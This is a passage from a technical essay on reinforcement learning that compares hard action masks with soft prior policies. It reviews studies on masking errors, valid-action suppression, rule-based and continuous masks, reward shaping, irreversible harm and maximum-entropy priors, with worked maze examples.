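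A common mistake is to sample actions from the masked policy but compute the update from the unmasked probabilities. In the example, a₂ would then receive −0.25 although the agent could never have chosen it. If the reward were −1, the signs would flip and the mistake would make a₂ more likely. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation* (2026), a paper on optical networks, describes the resulting instability. Nothing in training steers the unmasked policy towards valid actions, so their total probability can shrink. The ratio of unmasked to masked probabilities then approaches zero and training becomes unstable. The proposed fix includes a penalty that applies when valid actions have less total probability than they would under a uniform policy.

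*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a side effect of correct masking. Training lowers the logit of a valid action that turns out badly, but an invalid action's logit receives no gradient. A poor valid action can therefore end up with a lower logit than an invalid one. This is harmless as long as the mask stays in place.

### Masks against penalties

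The usual alternative to a mask is a reward penalty for invalid actions. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in µRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which the agent directs units to harvest resources. To act, the agent must select a square containing a unit that can take orders, and there are usually only two such squares. A random selection succeeds 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so masked agents could still make some other invalid choices. The unmasked agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. All agents trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The table gives average returns over four random seeds.

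| Map | With mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, but a penalty of 1 gave a return of zero. On the larger maps, no penalty worked. Most of the penalized agents there stopped selecting invalid squares but hardly ever harvested anything. Until an agent finds a reward, it can learn from penalties only what to avoid. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time, while the others took between 0.4% and 3.4%.

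Huang and Ontañón also tested the mistaken version of masking described above, and it did surprisingly well. On the smallest map it scored 59.6, because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest more. But on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking, and its policy changed much more sharply from one update to the next.

A mask requires someone to know in advance which actions are valid, and finding out can take a lot of work. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking the design against the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. They argue that penalties are a poor way to learn validity, because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is valid, with a noisy reward. A penalized agent may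 need to repeat an invalid action many times in the same state before it learns to avoid it, even though the first try was enough to show that the action is invalid there.

Reboul and colleagues study an idealized case in which validity depends on the sign of a linear score with d unknown coefficients, and every attempt reveals the exact score, giving one linear equation for the coefficients. Trying an action whose validity is still uncertain adds an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, and d such equations determine all the coefficients. An agent that avoids every action it can deduce is invalid therefore makes at most d invalid attempts. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The result relies on noiseless scores and on features that link different states. If every state-action pair has its own coefficient, as in the maze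 when each wall has to be tested separately, d is the number of pairs and the bound is of little use.

### Valid action suppression

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why agents without masks do so badly. Suppose an agent has to walk down a long corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". The action is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. By the time the agent arrives, it rarely tries to descend.

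Their theorem covers policies whose logits are linear in a set of features, z(s,a) = φ(s)·w(a), where φ(s) describes the state and w(a) is a list of weights for action a. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activations of the last layer before the output. Let s\* be an unvisited state where a is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

- at every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin;
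- the features of s\* have a positive inner product with a weighted average of the features of the visited states.

Each training step then lowers the logit of a at s\* by

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[ π(a|s) |A(s,a)| φ(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate, the average is over visited states, and A(s,a) is the advantage, which is how much better a is than the policy's average action. If the n actions start out equally likely and K is the sum of all the κ so far, then

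π(a|s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The proof relies on the logit changes in each state summing to zero over the actions. If the logit of action a falls by K, the other logits must rise by K in total, and by Jensen's inequality the softmax denominator cannot drop below its starting value. The numerator for a shrinks by a factor of e^K, so the probability of a falls by at least that factor. With 43 actions, a total decrease of about 5.4 in the logit is enough to reduce the probability from 0.023 to 0.0001.

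The first condition is slightly too weak. Policy-gradient updates lower the probability of actions that are worse than the policy's average, and an invalid action can be better than average even if it is worse than the best valid one. Suppose that in some cell of the maze, going north leads to the exit at a total cost of 10, bumping into the east wall costs 11, and going south or west costs 12. Under a uniform policy the average cost is 11.25, so training at first makes bumping more likely. As the agent learns to go north, the average cost approaches 10. Once it drops below 11, training makes bumping less likely and the argument holds.

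The bound is also exponential in K, which need not grow steadily with the number of training steps. Each κ is proportional to the current probability of a at the visited states, so the push weakens as the action becomes rare. But κ also grows with the size of the disadvantage, which a reward penalty increases, so a penalty should speed up the suppression. This may partly explain why the largest penalty did worst on Huang and Ontañón's smallest map.

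An entropy bonus is not a reliable remedy. In their preprint, Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability of a under such a bonus. In the notation used here, the limit is exp(−β r_max/(1 − γ)), where 1/β is again the weight of the bonus and r_max is the largest reward. With the settings of their largest network (1/β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999) and a largest reward of only 1, this limit is e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any protection. In the later version for the Reinforcement Learning Conference, they call the bonus "reactive rather than preventive", because it has no direct effect at a state until the agent visits it.

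They tested the mechanism in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are usually valid. "Descend" is valid only when the agent stands on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In the dungeon game MiniHack, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 when there was a door to open. The network activations for valid and invalid states were also strongly correlated, as the second condition requires.

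However, 100 million frames is only a tenth of the full Craftax run, and the unmasked agents recovered during the rest of it. At the end, the largest network had an average return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, out of a possible 226. For the two smaller networks, the mask raised the return from 26.9 to 30.4 and from 36.7 to 38.3. In a simpler version of the game, the largest network did slightly better without the mask. Some of the mask's advantage may also come from ruling out walking into lava, which is possible but fatal.

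These gaps are far smaller than those in µRTS, where unmasked agents learned almost nothing on the larger maps. Differences between the experiments could explain this. The Craftax agents trained 2,000 times longer, a random action in Craftax is valid 12% to 19% of the time, and an invalid action there carries no penalty beyond a wasted turn.

### Acting without the mask

A robot may train in a simulator that reports which actions are valid and then have to work without that information. Huang and Ontañón found that their agents still behaved sensibly to some extent without the mask, with returns of 17 to 34 out of 40. But Zabounidis and colleagues report that Craftax returns fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Each lost health point reduces the return by 0.1, so −0.9 is about what an agent would get by achieving nothing and losing nine health points.

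The two tests differed in how agents chose actions without the true mask. Huang and Ontañón sampled actions from the raw policy. On the larger maps, their agents wasted well over half of their 200 turns on squares with no suitable unit, but they could try again on the next turn. Raw policies keep some of what they learned because masked training raises the logits of good actions, which also makes them more likely relative to invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues instead applied a predicted mask, produced by a part of the network that is meant to classify actions as valid or invalid. This part was untrained in agents that had learned with a mask alone, so its output was arbitrary and could block actions the agent needed. The figure of −0.9 therefore reflects the effect of an arbitrary mask rather than the performance of the raw policy.

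They also found that, after masked training, the raw policy gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 even in states where it was invalid. Without its mask, such an agent would waste many turns, much as the µRTS agents did.

Their remedy is to train the classifier along with the policy. The network predicts each action's validity from the same internal features the policy uses, with the true mask as the training label. Errors count for more if they would change the policy more, as measured by the KL divergence between the policy under the true mask and under the predicted one. For this calculation they set the excluded logits to −20 instead of a huge negative number, which keeps the divergence finite.

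With this training, the largest network reached 48.8 in Craftax under true masks and 43.2 under predicted ones, a loss of 11% even though the classifier was right about 99% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2% because they compare the 43.2 with the 43.9 of the agent that never had a mask. In a further test, an agent trained with the classifier but without masks did equally well under predicted masks. Masked training therefore prevented the early suppression but gave no advantage in final return once the agent had to rely on predicted masks.

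### Masks from logical rules

In µRTS and Craftax, the mask depends only on the current state, but some rules also depend on the past. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues attach a logical formula about the history to each action, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank and must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent may open the valve only when the water level is at most 93 litres and the valve, if closed, has been closed for at least three seconds. To check such rules, the program needs only the current facts and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, so it doesn't have to store the whole history.

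Varricchione and colleagues add these truth values to the state and prove that the agent can then learn the best policy that obeys the rules, without breaking any rule during or after training. The proof assumes that at least one action is always permitted, and in practice the program must also observe the relevant facts correctly. The proof does not establish that the rules are good. For example, if a rule forbids moving east in a maze cell that has a door, the best permitted policy takes a longer route.

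Shields, an older method, offer similar guarantees but derive the permitted actions from a specification of how the whole system should behave. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment instead of writing a condition for every action, and the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Given the same information, past-time rules can express any restriction that a shield can.

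One of the experiments used a boat race in which each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching a checkpoint while moving clockwise adds 3, so the boat can gain reward by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. An agent trained with plain Q-learning did this and made no progress around the track. With a mask that permitted each direction of travel only after certain checkpoints, the agent learned to complete laps. In another experiment, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party. An agent that received extra rewards for following the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times, while the mask made violations impossible.

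### Continuous actions

A robot's motors accept any value within a range, so there is no list of logits to edit. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) starts from a convex set of permitted actions for each state and describes three ways to keep the agent's actions inside it. The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the set so that it falls inside. With the generator mask, the agent chooses a point in a cube and the mask maps the cube onto the set, which must be a zonotope (a shape that a linear map can produce from a cube). The distributional mask, the closest equivalent of a discrete mask, sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the set and rescales the rest.

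All three masks guarantee that the agent never acts outside the permitted set. This makes the agent safe only if every action in the set is safe, and computing such a set takes a good model of the system. In a navigation task with an obstacle, PPO without a mask had an average return of −71, and replacing each forbidden action with a random permitted one gave −60. The ray mask reached −20, the distributional mask −14 and the generator mask 19. In two tasks with a simulated quadrotor, random replacement did about as well as masking.

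The distributional mask was the slowest, and its gradient was flawed. Rescaling the density requires dividing by the probability that the original policy gives to the permitted set. This probability depends on the policy's parameters but is hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues treated it as a constant. The agent thus sampled from the masked policy but updated with the unmasked one, the same mismatch that Huang and Ontañón had tested for discrete actions. In a follow-up, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) report that treating the probability as a constant severely degrades performance. They instead estimate it by fitting one box inside the permitted set and another around it. With several boxes, the method also handles sets that are non-convex or in separate pieces.

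### Learning the facts behind the mask

A designer may know the rules of a task but have no program that can read the relevant facts from the agent's observations. For example, in a Sudoku shown as an image, the rule against repeating a digit is easy to state, but the agent sees only pixels. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains a network to infer the facts. The network assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the board, and its structure gives zero probability to any description that contradicts the rules, such as one with two digits in the same cell. The method then takes the most likely description and masks every action whose precondition is false in that description. Training requires only a record of whether each move led to a violation.

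This guarantees that the inferred description is logically consistent, but the description can still be wrong about the board, so Han and colleagues measured how often violations occurred. With the mask, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes had at least one violation across 16 puzzle tasks. For PPO without a mask, the share was above 98% in 14 of the 16 tasks.

If the mask still wrongly permits an action, the agent may try it, and the resulting violation becomes training data. The agent can't try an action that the mask wrongly excludes, so that error can be corrected only indirectly, using evidence about the same facts from other moves. A soft prior would leave such an action a small chance of being tried.

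## Discouraging an action without forbidding it

A soft prior leaves a discouraged action available, and the policy formula shows how much better than its rivals that action must be before the agent prefers it. In this section's version of the maze, the prior gives east a probability of 0.04 and north, south and west 0.32 each. (The next section shows where a figure like 0.04 can come from.)

### At the wall and at the door

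Suppose the agent is in a cell with a door and has correct estimates, with G equal to 1 for east and 2 for each other move. The policy formula then gives

π(east) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 e^(−β))

The table compares this with a uniform prior and with a mask that excludes east. It holds G fixed, although in a full problem G also changes somewhat with β.

| β | Soft prior | Uniform prior | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
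| near 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under the soft prior, east becomes more likely than any other single move once β exceeds ln 8, about 2.08. It becomes more likely than the other three together once β exceeds ln 24, about 3.18. Under the mask, its probability stays at zero for every β.

Although the agent starts slowly at doors, it bumps into fewer walls. If there is no door and east has a G of 3, the agent goes east with probability 0.015 at β = 1, compared with 0.11 under the uniform prior.

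The prior also affects the cells that lead to the door. The soft minimum at the door is 1.93 at β = 1, 1.71 at β = 4 and 1.32 at β = 10, while the true best cost is 1. An agent deciding whether to walk towards the door therefore overestimates the cost of doing so when β is small.

### The advantage an action needs

The same calculation works for any two actions. The agent takes a more often than a′ when

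ρ(a|s) exp(−βG(s,a)) > ρ(a′|s) exp(−βG(s,a′))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

G(s,a′) − G(s,a) > (1/β) ln( ρ(a′|s) / ρ(a|s) )

The right side is a handicap, in units of task cost, that the discouraged action has to overcome. For east it is 2.08/β, or about two steps at β = 1 and half a step at β = 4. Because the handicap grows with the logarithm of the cut in the prior, each tenfold reduction adds 2.30/β. Lowering east's prior from 0.04 to one in a million therefore raises the handicap only from 2.08/β to 12.7/β.

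As ρ(a|s) approaches zero, the handicap grows without limit, and a mask is the limiting case.

A rising β eventually overcomes any positive prior, but training ends at a finite β, so a very small prior can act as a mask for the whole run. In the noisiest of Fox and colleagues' grids, β ended at 12.5, where a one-in-a-million action would need an advantage of slightly more than one step to overcome its prior. In their cliff task, β ended at only 0.25, where an action with a prior of 0.04 would need an advantage of more than eight steps over one with a prior of 0.32. A designer who wants discouraged actions to remain reachable has to choose the prior and the schedule for β together.

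### Cromwell's rule

Bayesian statisticians have a similar objection to zeros. Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, nobody should give an event a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone shows it to be false or true. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese would not change their mind even if astronauts brought back samples of cheese.

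The policy formula also multiplies a prior by a factor, exp(−βG), so an action with zero prior probability keeps zero probability. The problem is worse for a learning agent. A person who rules out a hypothesis can still see evidence for it, but an agent that never goes east gets no evidence from its own moves about a door there. With an off-policy method, it can learn of the door by watching another agent. Its estimate for east will then be right, but the policy and the soft minimum will both still multiply the term for east by zero.

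A related norm in philosophy, called Regularity, requires a person's credence in any logically consistent proposition to be above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a 1955 defence by John Kemeny and Abner Shimony, who argued that someone who violates the norm will accept a set of bets that can lose money but cannot win any. For instance, a person certain that a cell has no door would see nothing wrong with a bet that loses money if there is a door and pays nothing otherwise. Critics answer that a possible loss is less damning than the sure loss in standard arguments of this kind.

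An outcome can have probability zero and still be possible. Someone who spreads belief evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, and this seems coherent. Similarly, a bell-shaped prior over motor torques gives every exact torque probability zero without excluding any of them. For continuous actions, a soft prior therefore needs a positive density over the whole range.

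A mask loses nothing when it excludes actions that are impossible by definition, such as chess moves that break the rules. A claim about the world, such as "there is no door in this cell", could be wrong, so a soft prior is safer unless observation has settled the question. If walls never move and a bump always reveals one, a single bump is enough to justify masking that move in that cell.

Unlike a Bayesian prior, the prior policy does not lose influence as observations accumulate. Bayes's rule multiplies in a new factor for each observation, but in the policy formula more observations only make the estimate of G more accurate. If β stays at 1, the agent at the door still goes east one time in ten after a million trips through it. The prior's influence fades only if β rises, so a schedule such as β = kt weakens the prior over time, as a growing sample does in Bayesian statistics.

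### A prior or a penalty

A designer could instead discourage east by adding a fixed penalty to its cost. With a uniform prior and β = 1, a penalty of 2.08 per east move gives the same policy at the door as the soft prior, with a probability of 0.10 for east. At β = 4, that probability is 0.69 with the soft prior but 0.004 with the penalty. As β grows, the soft prior's effect shrinks to zero, but the penalty still raises the cost of using the door from 1 to 3.08, so an agent that learns the penalized task perfectly will walk past every door.

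With a penalty below 1, the door would still be the best choice in the end. But the designer would need to know in advance how much a door saves, and a small penalty does less to prevent bumps early on. Dividing the penalty by β as training proceeds would solve this, and would amount to using a soft prior.

A lasting penalty makes sense when the reward for the task leaves something out. If each bump scratches the robot but the designer has counted only steps, the reward should also penalize bumps throughout training. A soft prior suits cases where the designer knows that an action seldom helps with the task as already defined. The agent can check that for itself, so the prior's influence should fade.

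### Can Q-learning use soft knowledge?

By 2015, researchers had found at least three ways for Q-learning to use soft knowledge, although Fox and colleagues wrote that year that it could not.

The simplest way to discourage an action is to choose the initial values in the table. Suppose the designer sets the estimated cost to 12 for east and 10 for the other moves, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each try of east keeps 90% of the old estimate, so after 20 tries the initial guess has a weight of 0.12. One lucky bump with a target of 6 lowers the estimate for east only from 12 to 11.4, and the minimum over all moves stays at 10. This soft penalty fades as evidence about east accumulates in that particular cell, which a single schedule for β across the whole table cannot achieve.

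Another way is reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add extra rewards of a certain form without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's ordinary reward, so that no loop through the states brings a net gain. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora 2011, first published in 2003) showed that this has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial values. The proof compares two agents with the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its old estimate already contains Φ(s) and its estimate for the next state already contains Φ(s′). Both therefore make the same correction at every step. Their action probabilities also match under any rule that depends only on differences between values,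 including ε-greedy.

A potential that depends only on the state adds the same amount to all four moves in a cell, so it cannot single out the move east. In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended the idea to potentials that also depend on the action. These can express the kind of advice Fox and colleagues had in mind.

Both methods are sensitive to details that a prior policy avoids. The designer has to guess values on the scale of the task's costs, while a prior needs only relative probabilities. Initial values also affect exploration. Wiewiora cites results showing that an agent whose initial values are too pessimistic may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the time is polynomial. Even a perfect potential can fail to help. *Improving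 the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the exact optimal values as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid and found that the speed of learning still depended on the initial table. It recommends starting slightly below the shaped value of the best actions, so that the best action rises above the others as soon as the agent has tried it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) similarly concludes that, for ε-greedy agents, the potential matters through how optimistic the initial values are relative to it.

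The third way is to bias exploration. An ε-greedy agent could draw its random moves from the soft prior instead of uniformly. With ε = 0.1, it would try a seemingly bad east move with probability 0.004 per visit instead of 0.025. That is still above zero, so the usual convergence result applies. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2008), in *Accelerating autonomous learning by using heuristic selection of actions*, used a heuristic to influence which actions a Q-learning agent takes. In their robot navigation experiments, even very simple heuristics sped up learning significantly. Biasing exploration doesn't remove the winner's curse, though, because a lucky bump still enters the minimum at full strength whenever α is high.

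The 2015 claim is therefore too broad. It holds for the Q-learning target, which takes a minimum over all available actions and cannot weight them individually. G-learning uses the prior to weight each action in every update until β has grown large, whereas Q-learning uses its initial values only once.

### A comparison on data preparation

*SoftPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the few direct experimental arguments for replacing a hard rule with a soft prior. Its agent prepares tables of data for a machine-learning model by choosing a sequence of operations, such as filling in missing values or rescaling columns. Choosing eight operations from a set of 24 gives about 110 billion possible sequences. CtxPipe, an earlier method, narrows the search by forbidding two operations of the same type in one sequence.

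On a dataset from a wall-following robot, the best known sequence is a quantile transformation, then standard scaling, then polynomial features. This rule excludes it because the first two steps belong to the same type. The sequence, which a separate search for near-optimal solutions found, reaches an accuracy of 0.962, compared with 0.946 for CtxPipe's own choice and 0.961 for SoftPipe.

SoftPipe discourages operations with a prior rather than forbidding them with a rule. A language model takes a summary of the data and gives each type of operation a probability, which every operation of that type inherits. The agent adds the logarithm of this probability to its own learned value for the operation and to a score from a ranking model that Chang and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier experiments. It then applies a softmax. The prior is soft only if the language model gives every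 type a probability above zero. Chang and colleagues assume this in their convergence theorem.

Over 18 datasets SoftPipe had an average accuracy of 0.835, compared with 0.806 for CtxPipe. It did better on 12 datasets, tied on four and did worse on two, and four of its wins account for more than three quarters of the total difference. But SoftPipe differs from CtxPipe in more than the missing rule, as the average scores of its reduced versions show:

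| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no prior or ranking model | 0.791 |
| With the language-model prior only | 0.801 |
| With the ranking model only | 0.804 |
| CtxPipe, with the hard rule | 0.806 |
| SoftPipe, with both | 0.835 |

With the language-model prior but without the ranking model, the agent scored slightly below CtxPipe. Plain Q-learning, which could also repeat a type, scored even lower, so removing the rule was not enough to beat CtxPipe. The prior did help a good deal when combined with the ranking model. To isolate the benefit of discouraging repeats instead of forbidding them, Chang and colleagues would need to run SoftPipe with CtxPipe's rule added, or CtxPipe with its rule replaced by a low probability, and they report neither experiment.

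They also state a theorem that a soft policy beats the best constrained choice by at least some fraction of the loss the constraint causes. This cannot hold in general, because if the constraint excludes nothing useful, the best constrained choice is also the best overall, and a soft policy that sometimes picks something worse must do worse on average. The wall-following example does show that a plausible rule can exclude the best solution. In this setting a bad choice wastes little more than the time needed to evaluate it, so there is little reason to accept the loss of the best solution.

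### Harm the agent cannot undo

The agent will sometimes take an action that is discouraged but still possible. If the probability of moving east is 0.04 per step, the chance of at least one east move in 50 steps is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.87. To bring that chance below 1%, the designer would have to lower the per-step probability to 0.0002. Over 250,000 steps, the length of Fox and colleagues' runs, the per-step probability would have to be about 4 in 100 million.

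Learning will lower the probability of a harmful action further, but usually only after the harm has occurred at least once and been included in the estimate of G. Until then, only the prior and the agent's exploration rule protect against it.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one cell in 20 has a door, a single try reveals whether it does, and finding a door saves one step on each of 100 later visits. A try in a new cell then saves five steps on average. If a failed try does harm equivalent to losing H steps, the average loss is 0.95H, so trying is worthwhile as long as H is below about 5.3. A bump that wastes one step is therefore acceptable, but if a failed try does damage equivalent to ten steps, a designer would do better to exclude the move unless doors are more common or more valuable.

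If harm is irreversible, this calculation can't include the later visits. A robot that has fallen down a staircase may never use what it learned from the fall. Irreversible harm also undermines the convergence theorems, which require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The agent could do that in the cliff task because it returned to the start after each fall.

For harm of this kind, a mask is the safer default, as long as the agent can recognise the dangerous states and has a safe action left in each. If the rule has valuable exceptions, the designer can look for them in a simulator or refine the rule's condition, for example by permitting the move only where a sensor detects a door. If the designer softened the rule instead, the agent would have to risk the harm to find the exceptions.

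Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about KL penalties in robotics. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, they point out that such a penalty gives limited safety guarantees during training, because it shapes what the agent eventually learns but does not directly control what it does while exploring. They also criticise methods that let a hand-written controller act first and then switch it off, because the controller cannot protect the agent when it later explores somewhere new. In their method, the controller and the learned policy each produce a distribution over actions, and the more certain one has more influence. The robot therefore falls back on the controller in unfamiliar states at any stage of training. This lowers the risk of catastrophic failure but does not eliminate it, and it depends on their assumption that the controller is safe.

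### Using masks and priors together

A designer can forbid some actions and merely discourage others. With the mask m(a|s) from the previous section, the combined prior is

ρ′(a|s) = m(a|s) ρ(a|s) / Σ m(b|s) ρ(b|s)

Masking other moves raises east's absolute probability, although east still needs the same advantage over south. If the mask excludes north, east's probability rises from 0.04 to 0.059. If it excludes both north and south, the probability rises to 0.11, and if east is the only move left, the agent must take it. A designer who wants a discouraged action to stay rare has to check which other actions the mask removes.

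Masks can also loosen during training. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAMEL* that masks for continuous actions assume some actions are strictly invalid, while designers often know only that some are probably poor. They had a language model write short programs to control simulated walking robots. At first, the agent may choose only actions within 0.3 of the program's suggestion. The probability that this limit applies on a given step falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training, after which the agent can choose from the full range of actions. The policy network also receives the current limits as an input, so it can learn to act with and without them.

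The programs were poor controllers. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the chosen program had a return of 408, compared with about 3,245 for a trained expert. A mask built around this program still made learning faster than having no mask, though not as fast as a mask built around the expert. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the program helped about as much as the expert. In Walker2d, the language model failed to produce a working two-legged gait, and the agent did about as well as without a mask. When Zhao and colleagues built the mask around random actions, the agent also ended close to the unmasked baseline, but an agent under a permanent random mask failed to learn. People had to choose each program from five candidates by watching videos, partly because a Hopper that stands still earns a return of about 1,000.

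Like a soft prior with rising β, this mask changes on a schedule, regardless of the evidence. It suits advice about what works. For dangerous actions, it would only postpone the first attempt, and the agent would have learned little about them in the meantime.

Fading is also undesirable when a prior expresses a social norm. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. The classifier scores a description of an action as acceptable or unacceptable. Throughout training, in the version called policy shaping, the agent multiplies each action's logit by the difference between the two scores and samples from the result. Two other versions multiply the reward by the classifier's output.

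In one text-based world, the agent is a post office clerk who earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the chance of a reward whenever it stops to help someone. The policy-shaping agent helped far more often than the others and earned about 40% of the highest reward observed. The two reward-based agents hardly helped, probably because helping earns no immediate reward and multiplying zero by any amount of approval still gives zero. In a second world, where a superhero can stop a robbery by violent or peaceful means, the reward-based agents almost always chose the peaceful route, while the policy-shaping agent favoured it less consistently.

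Multiplying logits, unlike applying a prior policy, can make a disapproved action more likely. If an action has a logit of −2 and the classifier's difference is −1, the product is +2. Adding the logarithm of a probability, as in the G-learning policy, always moves the logit in the intended direction. The classifier was also unreliable outside its comic strip. On average, it rated "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable (0.32 against 0.29) and "go south" as more unacceptable than acceptable (0.37 against 0.28). A designer who wanted to rule out the shooting would have to mask it.

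## Deriving a prior from what is known: the maximum-entropy principle

The maze examples so far have assumed that the designer can assign a probability, such as 0.04, to moving east. Fox and colleagues give no procedure for finding such numbers, but they cite a principle from Jaynes that provides one. The designer writes down what they know as constraints on the probabilities, then adopts the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them.

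Jaynes introduced the maximum-entropy principle in a 1957 paper on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of large systems, such as gases, from their particles. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how he showed that the physicists' entropy and the entropy of information theory follow from the same logic. On this view, statistical mechanics is a way of reasoning from incomplete information, and the method works just as well outside physics. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's later textbook, describes his approach as asking what to believe given "all and only the information one has". This is very similar to Fox and colleagues' advice to include everything known and nothing more.

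### What counts as information

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, limits the principle to testable information. A statement is testable if, for any proposed distribution, we can check unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it. "East is the right move in 4% of cells" is testable. Jaynes's example of an untestable statement is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This may well be relevant if Jones is wise, but we can't tell which distributions it excludes.

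Fox and colleagues give the example that moving into a wall is "usually (but not always) harmful". This is testable only once the designer decides what "usually" means. If it means more than half the time, then east is a good move less than half the time. A uniform prior gives east a probability of 0.25, which already satisfies this constraint, so the principle would leave the prior uniform. To lower the probability of east, the designer has to know something stronger, such as the 4% figure.

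### From constraints to a distribution

Testable information often takes the form of averages. For each piece of information k, there is a function f_k(a) of the action and a known average F_k. The designer maximises the entropy H(p) subject to Σ p(a) = 1 and Σ p(a) f_k(a) = F_k. As in the derivation of the policy formula, we add a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

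−log p(a) − 1 + λ₀ + Σ λ_k f_k(a) = 0

Solving for p(a) and normalising gives an exponential form:

p(a) = exp( Σ λ_k f_k(a) ) / Z, where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all actions

The multipliers λ_k take whatever values make the averages come out right.

To see that this is the maximum, call the solution p\* and let q be any other distribution that meets the constraints. The logarithm of p\* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions f_k, and q gives each of those functions the same average as p\* does. Therefore −Σ q(a) log p\*(a) equals H(p\*). The same sum also equals H(q) + KL(q‖p\*), so

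H(p\*) = H(q) + KL(q‖p\*)

The divergence is positive unless q and p\* are the same, so p\* has a higher entropy than any other distribution that meets the constraints. The principle therefore gives a single answer when the list of actions is finite and the constraints are on averages. Williamson (2024), however, argues in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* that the principle must be generalised before it can apply to first-order inductive logic, where statements can contain terms such as "every" and "some".

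Jaynes's best-known illustration is a die. Someone reports that the average over many throws was 4.5, whereas a fair die averages 3.5, and gives no other information. Here f(i) = i, so the probability of face i is proportional to e^(λi), and λ has to be 0.371 for the average to be 4.5. Each face is then 1.45 times as likely as the one below it:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
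| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The maximum-entropy distribution has an exponential form, which is never zero, so it gives every outcome some probability unless the constraints rule that outcome out. An average of exactly 6, for example, rules out the first five faces of a die. A die that shows only fours and fives, half the time each, also averages 4.5, but adopting that distribution would assume that the other four faces never come up, which the reported average does not imply. For a prior policy, the principle therefore produces a soft prior by default and a mask only when the designer's knowledge requires one.

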